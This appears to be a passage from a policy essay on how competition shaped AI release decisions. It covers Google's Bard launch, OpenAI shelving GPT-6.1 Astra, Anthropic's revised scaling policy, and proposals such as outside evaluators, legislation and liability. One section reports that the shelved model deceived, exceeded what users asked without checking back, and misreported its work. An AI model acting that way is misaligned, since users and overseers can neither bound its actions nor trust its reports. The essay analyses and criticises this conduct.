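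More than 150 people were asked for interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may lean towards people with a grievance or little to lose. The study also has no comparison group of companies under less pressure. Still, it suggests that the problem is older than the chatbot race. An interview study of 17 ethics professionals, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), had already described a belief inside companies that ethics should give way when it hurts profits. Ali and colleagues traced launch deadlines to leaders' wish to beat investors' expectations, a pressure that can exist even when no rival is a few weeks ahead, so competition probably made an existing weakness worse.

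### Did Bard improve, or did the standard fall?

Google's executives have said that in 2022 LaMDA was too toxic and inaccurate to release. By March 2023, Google had released Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, to the public. Either the model had improved enough to meet Google's standard for release, or Google had lowered that standard.

Bard probably improved somewhat. Gennai told the Times that further training and guardrails had made it safer. But Google has not published before-and-after results from the same test, so nobody outside the company can measure the change. According to people familiar with the process, the two reviewers who opposed the launch took the safeguards into account and still thought Bard was not ready.

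Google lowered its standard, whether or not Bard also improved. Gennai's suggestion of lower launch scores and the plan to "recalibrate" risk both came within about two months of ChatGPT's release, so Google was preparing to lower its standard before it could know how good Bard would be in March.

Lowering the standard for release was not necessarily wrong. Google's AI Principles called for weighing benefits against risks, and ChatGPT's first weeks provided evidence of benefits that Dean says the company had underestimated. Restricting access also reduced the number of people a bad answer could harm. Fear of losing customers to OpenAI is a weaker reason because it concerns Google's interests rather than those of Bard's users. Gennai said in a statement to Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had approved the launch, but she did not give their reasoning, so we can't tell how much each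 consideration counted.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did badly in the company's own safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and the other about reporting what it had done.

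This is good evidence that a company in a fierce race can still let test results stop a launch. But the company also had relatively little to lose by stopping then. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, after slowing that model down for extra safety tests (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), so customers already had a new model to use. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product as well as an unsafe one. And the announcement came during an industry push to slow down, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

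Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this has not happened yet. It also contains some stricter commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that competitors are doing the same.

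Competition was one of several reasons for the change. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It had met its existing safeguard standard at reasonable cost. But an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor repeated the remark in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any laboratory's promises.

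Caution required a different sacrifice in each case. OpenAI gave up one model with measured faults. Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have required it to stop for an unknown time while its rivals continued. Competition seems to weaken open-ended promises more than decisions about a single product. Bard was also a single product, but Google had no earlier chatbot on the market to fall back on in March 2023.

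### Proposed remedies

The most direct response to the Bard case would be to let reviewers block a launch. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues wanted a milder version, in which leaders would make early reviews compulsory and give ethics staff the authority to require changes. If Bard's two reviewers could have blocked its launch, Gennai could not have set aside their recommendation by editing their document. But executives choose the reviewers and can reorganise them, as Google did in 2024. A veto also wouldn't change the points in the two-company example, so the pressure would shift to the reviewers. A more modest rule that required senior leaders to see the reviewers' unaltered recommendation and answer it in writing might last longer.

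Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups in November. Customers can rarely judge a model's safety for themselves, so published findings could restore some of the reputational penalty for releasing an unsafe one. They could also help companies trust one another. In the race modeled in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing how capable a rival is can increase the danger, so evaluators may need to take some care over what they publish. Reports on safeguards are less likely to have this effect. Evaluators still can't stop a release, and they need the company's permission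 for access.

Rules that applied to every company would change the incentives for all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

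OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that safeguards were adequate before each further step. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal did not specify where the first threshold should lie or how a laboratory would pass the check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends commercial competition, on the grounds that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies can compete on products while sharing a minimum standard of safety, as Askell and colleagues argued, but an agreement about when to release products could easily become collusion.

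Voluntary agreements also have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compared the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a self-regulation programme in the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. That favours legislation like Amodei's over a pact between companies.

Both proposals mainly address dangers from the most powerful models, not the sort of harm that worried Bard's reviewers. A chatbot that gives dangerous everyday advice could meet every limit on superhuman ability. Liability fits that problem better. Askell and colleagues thought drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and the market make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. The Munich and Aachen orders begin to do the same for AI companies when their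 products make false statements about people and businesses. If courts hold a company responsible for what its AI says, it may face a penalty for rushing a release even if it calls the product an experiment.
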